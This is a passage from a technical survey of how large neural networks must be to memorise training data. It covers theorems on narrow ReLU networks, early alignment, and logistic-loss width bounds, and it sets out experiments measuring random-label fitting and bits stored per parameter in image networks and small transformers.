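where the sum runs over the units active on example i. Gradient flow keeps aⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² constant for each unit, so an output weight that starts larger than ‖wⱼ‖ can never shrink to zero or change sign. The rate therefore stays positive, however far the weights move. Lazy-training proofs, by contrast, need the Jacobian to stay nearly constant.

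To see why an example keeps an active unit, suppose its label yᵢ is positive and consider only the units with positive output weights. If the network's output on xᵢ is positive, at least one of these units is active, because no other unit can contribute a positive amount. If the output is zero or negative, the error on example i is at least yᵢ, and this error pushes up the largest weighted sum among these units. The other examples may push the sum down with a combined error of order √N, but an overlap below 1/√N makes their push weaker than example i's. The sum therefore rises before it can reach zero.

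Each example needs at least one unit of this kind at the start. A random unit is active on a given example with probability ½, and its output weight has the right sign with probability ½. The probability that none of the m units meets both conditions is (3/4)^m, so the chance that some example lacks a suitable unit is at most N(3/4)^m. For 10,000 examples, this bound drops below 0.01 at 49 units. The theorem's simpler formula gives 56.

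For exactly perpendicular inputs, Dana and colleagues show that order log N units are also necessary. With such inputs, training on other examples cannot activate a unit that is off for a given example, so the unit stays off for that example. If an example starts with no active units, gradient flow can never fit it. With Gaussian starting weights and 19 units, the chance that this happens to at least one of 10,000 examples is about 1.9%.

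Two ReLU units are enough to fit data whose inputs are nearly perpendicular. Such inputs are linearly independent, so some w satisfies w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every example, and two ReLUs can compute w·x as σ(w·x) − σ(−w·x). Optimisation guarantees for the same data require a few dozen units.

### Few units, many parameters

A network of width log N can still have many parameters, because each unit has d incoming weights. For 10,000 inputs to be perpendicular to one another, d must be at least 10,000, so 56 units have at least 560,000 parameters, or 56 per example. Random inputs need far more dimensions, because their overlap is about √(N/d), which is below 1/√N only when d exceeds N². For random data, Dana and colleagues require 8 log(N/ε) units, or 111, and d of order N², or 100 million. If we ignore the constant in d, this network has about 11 billion parameters, or more than a million per example.

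The running example, with d = 1,000, far exceeds the theorem's limit on overlap. For inputs of length one, the overlap is at least N/d − 1 = 9, whereas the limit is 0.01.

The condition on the output weights also matters, and PyTorch's default initialisation does not meet it. Dana and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular inputs, two units and labels of opposite sign. Both output weights start close to zero, and fitting the positive label, which is larger in magnitude, makes both positive. Training on the negative label then makes both units inactive on that input before either output weight can become negative again, so the error on that input never disappears.

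In experiments, training succeeded with far more examples than the theorem covers. The inputs were random with d = 100, and the labels were random real numbers unrelated to the inputs. The theorem covers about √d examples, which is ten here, ignoring constants. Training nearly always succeeded with up to 2,900 examples and almost never with more than 3,100. By the paper's formula, these networks had 39 units and 3,939 parameters, or about 1.3 parameters per example at the threshold. At a fixed width, the threshold grew in proportion to d, so Dana and colleagues think a proof for N proportional to d is feasible.

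### Early alignment

When there are many more examples than dimensions, their pushes no longer act separately. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study labels of the form

y = β·x + noise

and a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. The inputs have a symmetric distribution, so x and −x are equally likely. Their other assumptions make the coordinates nearly uncorrelated and keep β·x away from zero. The starting weights are small, with scale κ/√m for κ at most of order 1/d, and each output weight is at least twice as large as its unit's incoming weight vector. Once N exceeds order d³ log d, with high probability gradient flow ends near the least-squares linear fit, whatever the width. It does not interpolate the noisy labels.

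The cause is early alignment, in which the units turn towards a few shared directions while their weights are still small. At the start, the network's output is close to zero, so the error on each example is almost exactly its label. A unit's incoming weights then change at the rate aD(w), where

D(w) = (1/N) Σ yₖxₖ

and the sum runs over the examples on which the unit is active. The weights are of order κ/√m and so is their rate of change. A unit can therefore turn through a large angle in a time that does not depend on κ, whereas growing to a useful size takes a time of order log(1/κ).

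For the linear rule, replacing x with −x leaves (β·x)x unchanged, so any half of the space contributes half of the total, and D(w) is nearly the same for every unit. With uncorrelated coordinates of variance one, it is close to β/2. Units therefore turn towards β if their output weights are positive and towards −β if they are negative.

If D(w) is exactly β/2 and β has length one, output weights grow at most like e^(t/2), while the tangent of half the angle between a positive unit and β shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t/2). By the time an output weight has grown a thousandfold, a unit that started at 90° to β is within about 0.12° of β, and one that started at 170° is within about 1.3°.

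After this phase, all the positive units are active on the examples with β·x > 0, and all the negative units are active on the rest. The units in each group grow together until they reach the least-squares fit to their half of the data, where training stops. The final function is almost linear, because it is the difference of two ReLUs pointing in nearly opposite directions.

### Why extra units do not help

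Extra units don't help because D(w) turns them towards the same two directions. For units active on the same examples, every derivative is a linear function of x on those examples and zero elsewhere. Each of the two groups therefore adds at most d to the rank of the Jacobian, so the rank is at most 2d however many units there are. When N is much larger than 2d, the gradient can be zero while the errors are far from zero.

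Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, had already proved that interpolation can fail in this way. They describe early alignment for general datasets and give a simple dataset on which a network with small enough initial weights converges to a spurious stationary point, even with infinitely many units and unlimited training time. Earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks converge to a global minimum rely on the units continuing to point in every direction. Early alignment can prevent this when the activation has a kink, as the ReLU does.

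The later paper's experiments used a network of 10,000 units and Gaussian inputs with five coordinates, and ran stochastic gradient descent for eight million steps. The network fitted 500 noisy examples exactly but stopped doing so at around 3,000. An exact fit still existed at 3,000, because the network had more units than examples and 60,000 parameters, or 20 per example. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the units were closely aligned with the least-squares direction (cosine above 0.9 in absolute value), up from 31% with 500. The remaining units lowered the training loss slightly but had little effect on predictions. The test loss was close to the noise level, so failing to fit the noise improved the predictions.

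The experiments did not use the theorem's special starting weights or keep β·x away from zero, which suggests that these assumptions matter more for the proof than for the phenomenon. The change was similar but more gradual when the labels came from a network of five ReLUs. The same was true with GELU, a smooth activation, under either stochastic gradient descent or Adam, even though infinitely wide smooth networks should interpolate.

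The growth rate d³ is less certain, partly because two values of d are too few to establish an exponent. With ten coordinates, the network stopped interpolating at around 10,000 examples and came close to the least-squares fit only at around 80,000. Boursier and Flammarion consider the first figure roughly consistent with d³. But doubling d should multiply the threshold by eight, and 10,000 is only about 3.3 times the 3,000 for five coordinates.

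### Steps too large for a noisy fit

Gradient descent can also miss an exact fit if its steps are too large. Near a minimum with curvature h in some direction, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size. The distance shrinks only if h < 2/η, so gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum where h is larger than 2/η.

In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study networks with one hidden layer and a single input coordinate. They prove that, at any stable minimum, a weighted total of the function's changes in slope is at most about 1/η, where η is the step size. Suppose N inputs on an interval have noisy labels. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/N apart but their labels differ by a fixed typical amount, so an exact fit has slopes of order N. The slope changes by about this much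 at about N points, so the total change is of order N². A stable minimum can therefore fit the labels exactly only if the step size is at most of order 1/N², or about 10⁻⁸ for 10,000 examples, however wide the network is.

This does not contradict the convergence theorems, which choose the step size to suit the data. It also does not explain the failure under early alignment, because gradient flow corresponds to infinitely small steps. Boursier and Flammarion checked this by continuing a run on 8,000 examples while reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. The loss fell only from about 0.082 to just above 0.0815. A second test is more informative, because the steps late in that run were too small to change much. Training from scratch at a learning rate of 0.001 again ended near the least-squares fit.

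### Class labels need only the right sign

Regression requires N equations to hold exactly, while classification into two classes requires only N inequalities, yᵢf(xᵢ) > 0 with yᵢ = ±1. If every output has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1, an error of 0.1 in each output leaves every classification correct but would spoil an exact fit. A proof for classification can therefore tolerate a larger difference between the network and its linear approximation, so it requires less width.

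In *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) train the hidden weights of a ReLU network with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf(x))). Like Li and colleagues, they assume that a weight change of length at most one separates the classes with margin γ to first order, but they state this assumption in the limit of infinite width. They also assume that no single unit accounts for too much of the change.

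Because one direction improves every example at once, the weights have to travel only a distance of

R = 4(√(2 log(4N/p)) + log(4/ε))/γ

to bring the average loss below ε, where 3p is the allowed failure probability. With the squared loss and arbitrary labels, the distance in the earlier derivation was of order √N. The theorem requires

m ≥ 4096R²/γ⁶,

which grows only like a power of log N if γ is fixed. Such growth is called polylogarithmic.

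The formula improves the growth rate, but its constants are still too large to give a practical width. A misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, so an average loss below (log 2)/N guarantees that the network classifies every example correctly. To reach that target with 10,000 examples, p = 0.01 and γ at its largest possible value of ½, the formula requires about 4.6 billion units.

The size of γ depends on the data. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes with margin γ₀, then γ is at least γ₀/2. In the d-dimensional noisy 2-XOR data, the label depends only on which of the first two coordinates is non-zero. No hyperplane separates these classes, but γ is at least 1/(60d). This dataset can contain up to 2^d examples, so 1/γ may grow no faster than log N.

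Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, show that polylogarithmic width is also enough for deep networks, even when a small fraction of the examples violate the margin. Their proof needs the error of the linear approximation to be below a constant, 1/8, whereas earlier proofs for deep networks needed it to be as small as the target loss.

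In both theorems, the required width grows slowly as the target loss shrinks, so neither shows that the logistic loss tends to zero for a network of fixed width. For the loss to tend to zero, the weights would have to grow without limit, because the loss is positive for every finite output. In *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?*, Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021) prove that the loss does tend to zero for networks with smoothed ReLUs when the inputs form four tight clusters, two for each class, with opposite classes well separated. At polylogarithmic width, the first gradient step makes the loss very small, and suitable step sizes then drive it to zero at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

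### Random labels

If the labels are random, no weight change can move every output far in the right direction. The smallest improvement on any example is at most the average, and with random signs the contributions to that average largely cancel. Ji and Telgarsky prove that, with probability 0.9, γ is then at most 1/√(20N). The distance R is again at least of order √N. The required width is proportional to 1/γ⁸, apart from logarithms, so it is at least of order N⁴. For 10,000 examples, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁸ units.

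Chen and colleagues also have a theorem that covers random labels and assumes only that inputs from different classes are at least φ apart. The weights may then have to move about N^(3/2) times as far as with a fixed margin. The width grows like the eighth power of the distance they move, which gives a width of N¹²L²²/φ⁴.

Such large powers are not always necessary. In Daniely's theorems, networks with about N/d units fit random labels on random inputs. But polylogarithmic width is too small for random labels when d is fixed. At constant depth, fitting arbitrary class labels takes at least order N/log N parameters, and a network of polylogarithmic width has far fewer once N is large.

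### The conditions side by side

| Result | Inputs | Labels | Start | Loss | Width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | Nearly perpendicular | Any real, bounded away from zero | Any scale, large output weights relative to hidden ones | Squared | log N | Exact fit |
| Boursier and Flammarion, 2025 | Symmetric, N above order d³ log d | Linear rule plus noise | Small, large output weights relative to hidden ones | Squared | Any | Near least squares, no exact fit |
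| Qiao and colleagues | One coordinate | Real, noisy | Any | Squared | Any | No stable exact fit unless steps are of order 1/N² |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Length one | ±1 with margin γ | Gaussian | Logistic | Polylogarithmic for fixed γ | Average loss below ε |
| Chen and colleagues | Length one | ±1, most with a fixed margin | Gaussian | Logistic | Polylogarithmic in N, polynomial in L | Loss of order ε |
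| Chatterji and colleagues | Four tight clusters | ±1, one per cluster | Small Gaussian | Logistic | Polylogarithmic | Loss tends to zero |

The top two rows describe nearly the same network and training method but opposite results, because they cover very different numbers of examples. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, random inputs are close enough to perpendicular only up to about 32 examples, while the failure theorem starts at about seven billion. Neither theorem covers the range in between, which includes the running example. Early alignment is harmless for exactly perpendicular inputs because the number of directions that attract units grows like 2^N, which keeps the units from collapsing into two groups.

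The scale of the starting weights can also change whether training fits the same data. Lazy training can fit noisy labels from a linear rule if the output scale is large enough and there are enough units, because the units keep nearly all their random directions. When the starting weights are small, the units align before the network's output has grown enough to change the errors.

The number of parameters per example does not predict whether training succeeds either. In the experiments of Dana and colleagues, about 1.3 parameters per example were enough to fit random labels in 100 dimensions. But 20 were not enough to fit noisy linear labels in five dimensions when training began from a small initialisation.

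## How large do networks need to be in training experiments?

In training experiments, the number of parameters a network needs to fit N random labels usually grows roughly in proportion to N. Small networks with one hidden layer need about one parameter per real-valued label. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, need about six to nine parameters per label when each label is chosen from a long list. Most convergence proofs require far larger networks. Each experiment measures what one training procedure achieves, so a network that fails in one experiment may succeed under a different procedure.

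### Random labels on real images

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. The researchers replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a random choice among the ten classes, and kept these labels fixed throughout training.

Random labels test only fitting, because they leave no pattern to exploit. If the labels followed a linear rule, a model with d + 1 parameters could fit any number of examples, so fitting them would be a poor measure of how much it can store. With random labels, 49,999 of them give no information about the last, so the weights have to store every one. The trained networks classified about 10% of new images correctly, no better than guessing.

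The table covers two convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and two fully connected ones.

| Network | Parameters | Parameters per image | Random labels fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 33 | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 28 | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 ReLUs | 1,735,178 | 35 | 100% |
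| One hidden layer of 512 ReLUs | 1,209,866 | 24 | 99.34% |

The network with one hidden layer misclassified only about 330 images, although its width was about 1% of N. After cropping, each image had 2,352 numbers. For random inputs of that dimension, the theorems of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi would require about a million units with a smooth activation and 480 million with ReLUs, ignoring constants. Photographs are not random points on a sphere, so the theorems do not strictly apply, but the widths they give are vastly larger than the network's.

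On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes. The researchers had not adjusted the training settings for random labels and thought doing so might raise the figure to 100%.

These experiments do not show how small a network can be and still memorise the labels. A random choice among ten classes carries log₂10, or about 3.3, bits of information, so the CIFAR-10 labels contain about 166,000 bits. That is only about 0.1 bits per parameter, well below what networks stored in later experiments.

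### Where does fitting begin?

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi looked for the smallest network that could fit random labels. They trained networks with one hidden layer on random points from the unit sphere, with independent Gaussian numbers as labels. For N = 100 and N = 200, they varied both the width m and the input dimension d up to 25, with ten runs for each pair. A run succeeded if the error norm ‖f − y‖ fell below 0.25% of ‖y‖ within 15,000 steps.

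For both softplus and ReLU networks, training began to succeed close to the curve md = N, and the match was tighter for the larger dataset. The table compares this transition with the widths in the theorems for d = 20, ignoring constants.

| N | Width at the transition | Theorem for softplus | Theorem for ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 5 | 500 | 12,500 |
| 200 | about 10 | 2,000 | 200,000 |

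Doubling N doubled the width that training needed. The softplus theorem's width quadruples, and the ReLU theorem's grows sixteenfold.

The transition is also about as low as it could be, and gradient descent succeeded at nearly every size where the parameter count allows a fit. Fitting arbitrary real labels takes at least N trainable parameters, and the network has md of them if training changes only the hidden weights, as in the theorems. The threshold was also of order N parameters in the simulations of Montanari and Zhong and in the deep-network experiment of Bombari and colleagues.

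These datasets are small and random, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi warn that the worst datasets may behave differently. Nearly identical inputs with different labels, for instance, could require much larger networks. The threshold also depends on the training method. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary training failed on narrow tanh networks with four hidden weights per example.

### Width and training time for random image labels

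In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) looked for the threshold on CIFAR-10. Their base network has three convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 256 units, and they scaled all its widths by factors from 1/16 to 8. They trained each version on 3,125 to 50,000 images, using true labels, random labels, or random pixels in place of the images. Each of the 240 runs stopped when the network fitted every example or after 100 passes through the data.

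With random labels, the required width grew roughly like N^0.4, so sixteen times as many images required about three times the width. Since the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, it grew roughly like N^0.8. This is slightly slower than proportional growth, but the difference is too small to establish reliably from this experiment. Proportional growth would require widths of order N^0.5, and over this range of N the two exponents give increases in width that differ by a factor of only 1.3. The tested widths were a factor of two apart, with one run for each setting.

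Networks trained on random pixels needed more width than those trained on random labels, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 when the batch size and learning rate stayed fixed. Networks trained on true labels needed the least width, with an exponent between 0.2 and 0.4.

Attri and Guth also measured how long training took for the network at four times the base width. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of passes needed to fit 95% of the random labels was close to

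34.7 + b/N,

where b is about 75,000. This is 59 passes for 3,125 images but only 36 for 50,000. Attri and Guth found the decrease surprising, because one random label carries no information about another, and they do not identify a cause.

Each training step used 108 images, so the b/N passes in the formula amount to about 700 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Training therefore behaves as if it had a fixed start-up period of that length, followed by about 35 passes through the data. The value of b was almost the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, so the start-up period seems to depend little on what the network is fitting.

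### Bits per parameter

Parameters per example are hard to compare across tasks, because a choice among 1,000 labels carries more information than a choice between two. Several recent experiments therefore count bits. A random choice among C equally likely labels carries log₂C bits. If a trained network assigns probability pᵢ to the correct label of example i, the total it has stored is

Σᵢ (log₂C + log₂pᵢ).

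Uniform guessing gives zero, and complete confidence in every correct label gives N log₂C. A confident wrong answer counts against the total.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used this measure on two-layer transformers with about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters. Each example consisted of four random symbols and a random label, all from a list of 115. They trained each of six network sizes twice on each of eight dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 9,300 examples, for 96 runs. For each network, they took the largest amount stored on any of the datasets.

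This maximum grew by 0.785 bits for each additional parameter. A choice among 115 labels carries 6.85 bits, so storing each additional label takes about 8.7 parameters. The fitted line puts the largest network's storage at about 16,800 bits, equivalent to about 2,460 labels. The number of labels it could predict with complete confidence may be smaller, because partly confident predictions also add to the total bits.

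Other experiments found higher values. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. They used random sequences so that the models could not save space by learning general patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts, such as the attributes of invented people.

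Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could fit a given number of random facts. Each fact had the form "Paris, capital of, France", and the network had to produce the third item from the first two. With 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, a width of 19 was enough.

| Experiment | Data | Bits per parameter | Parameters per example |
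|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.6 | not comparable |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Artificial facts | 2 | not comparable |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, 16,640 possible answers | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels, 115 possible | 0.785 | 8.7 |

The last column has no number for Morris and colleagues because their examples are whole sequences, not single labels. If 3.6 bits per parameter also applied to classification, one parameter could store about one label from ten classes, and a label from 1,000 classes would need nearly three parameters.

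Such conversions assume that only the number of bits matters, which is not always true. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) merged the 100 classes of the image collection CIFAR-100 into fewer, larger ones and trained convolutional networks on random labels. The networks fitted more images when there were more classes, even though each label then carried more bits. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that random labels are harder to fit with few classes because the network must treat many dissimilar images alike.

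All these values are small compared with the number of bits in a weight. Song and Ye used 32-bit weights, so their networks stored random labels in about 2.5% of the available bits. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the weights to 8 bits and still found 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of the available bits. When each weight stores this little, the number of parameters stays proportional to N, whereas bit extraction relies on about √N bits in each weight.

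### Which parameters count?

Basareh and colleagues report that the smallest sufficient width grows only like log N. Whether this contradicts proportional growth depends on which parameters are counted. A transformer's embedding table holds a list of adjustable numbers for each entity, and the length of each list equals the width. In the network of width 19, this table has 316,217 parameters, about 99% of the total. The rest of the network has 4,617, or fewer than one for every ten facts.

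Every new entity adds a row to the table, so the total still grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. For datasets of 1,560 facts or more, Basareh and colleagues measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off.

They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while changing the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table is much smaller, and the network needed a width of 45. Their formula for a one-layer network gives totals of about 55,800 and 33,600 parameters, or 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter. Storage per parameter fell by only about a fifth, although the width grew by a factor of 7.5.

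### How to read a failed training run

A successful training run proves that some weights fit the dataset. If training keeps succeeding on fresh random labels, such weights probably exist for most labellings of similar inputs, so the weights can hold at least enough information to distinguish those labellings. This is weaker than memorisation capacity, which requires suitable weights to exist for every labelling.

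A failed run proves much less, because suitable weights may exist that the optimiser did not find, the step size may have been wrong, or training may have stopped too early. The largest amount that a network stores in training is therefore a lower bound on what it could store. Song and Ye make this point about their own figure. They also trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, and dropout, which randomly switches off units. Both can make it harder to fit random labels.

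Some training failures in the experiments had nothing to do with network size. The small AlexNet fitted 99.82% of the random CIFAR-10 labels without weight decay but failed to converge with it. In Attri and Guth's experiments with random pixels, the network at four times the base width failed to fit 12,500 or more images within 100 passes when they raised the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size. When they held both fixed, the network needed fewer passes as the dataset grew.

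Time limits matter most near the threshold. For random labels, Song and Ye found that the average number of passes needed to reach 99% accuracy was about

12 × e^(11.1f),

where f is the dataset's information content as a fraction of the network's measured capacity. This is about 190 passes at a quarter of capacity and 3,100 at half. Their limit was 5,000 passes, which the formula reaches at 54%. A limit of 500 would have made the same networks appear too small at about a third of capacity. The averages leave out 1,076 of the 4,400 runs, which never reached 99%, so the true times probably rise even faster. Song and Ye also measured accuracy with dropout switched on, and switching it off made the times two to fourteen times shorter.

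Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tried to rule out runs that had stopped too early. They increased the number of images until training failed, then retried each failed run from three new random starts. They also checked that the gradient was small, that the loss had settled and that no direction had negative curvature. Even with these checks, their networks fitted significantly fewer random labels than they had parameters, though the number of labels fitted grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

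These checks show that training has finished, but they don't show that no better weights exist. With true labels, stochastic gradient descent fitted more images than gradient descent on the full dataset, so some of the full-batch failures came from the optimiser. With small transformers, Basareh and colleagues instead found that random batches caused sudden jumps in the loss, which made the required width look larger. Training on all the facts at every step removed the jumps.

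Poor training settings can even change the apparent growth rate. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the smallest successful width grew like N^0.75 instead of log N. The number of parameters outside the embedding table then grew like N^1.5, faster than the number of facts, N. Tuning weight decay and the learning-rate schedule as well removed most of this growth, with the same architecture and kind of data. Shorter training can also reduce measured capacity. Basareh and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter fell to 1 bit when the model saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000.

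The number of examples that bit-extraction networks of constant width can memorise grows almost like L², where L is the depth. When Basareh and colleagues added layers to a transformer of width 8, up to a total of 16, the number of facts it could fit grew more slowly than L. But successful runs with two or more layers typically used between 77% and 91% of the permitted training steps, compared with 51% for one layer, so longer training might have let the deeper networks fit more facts.
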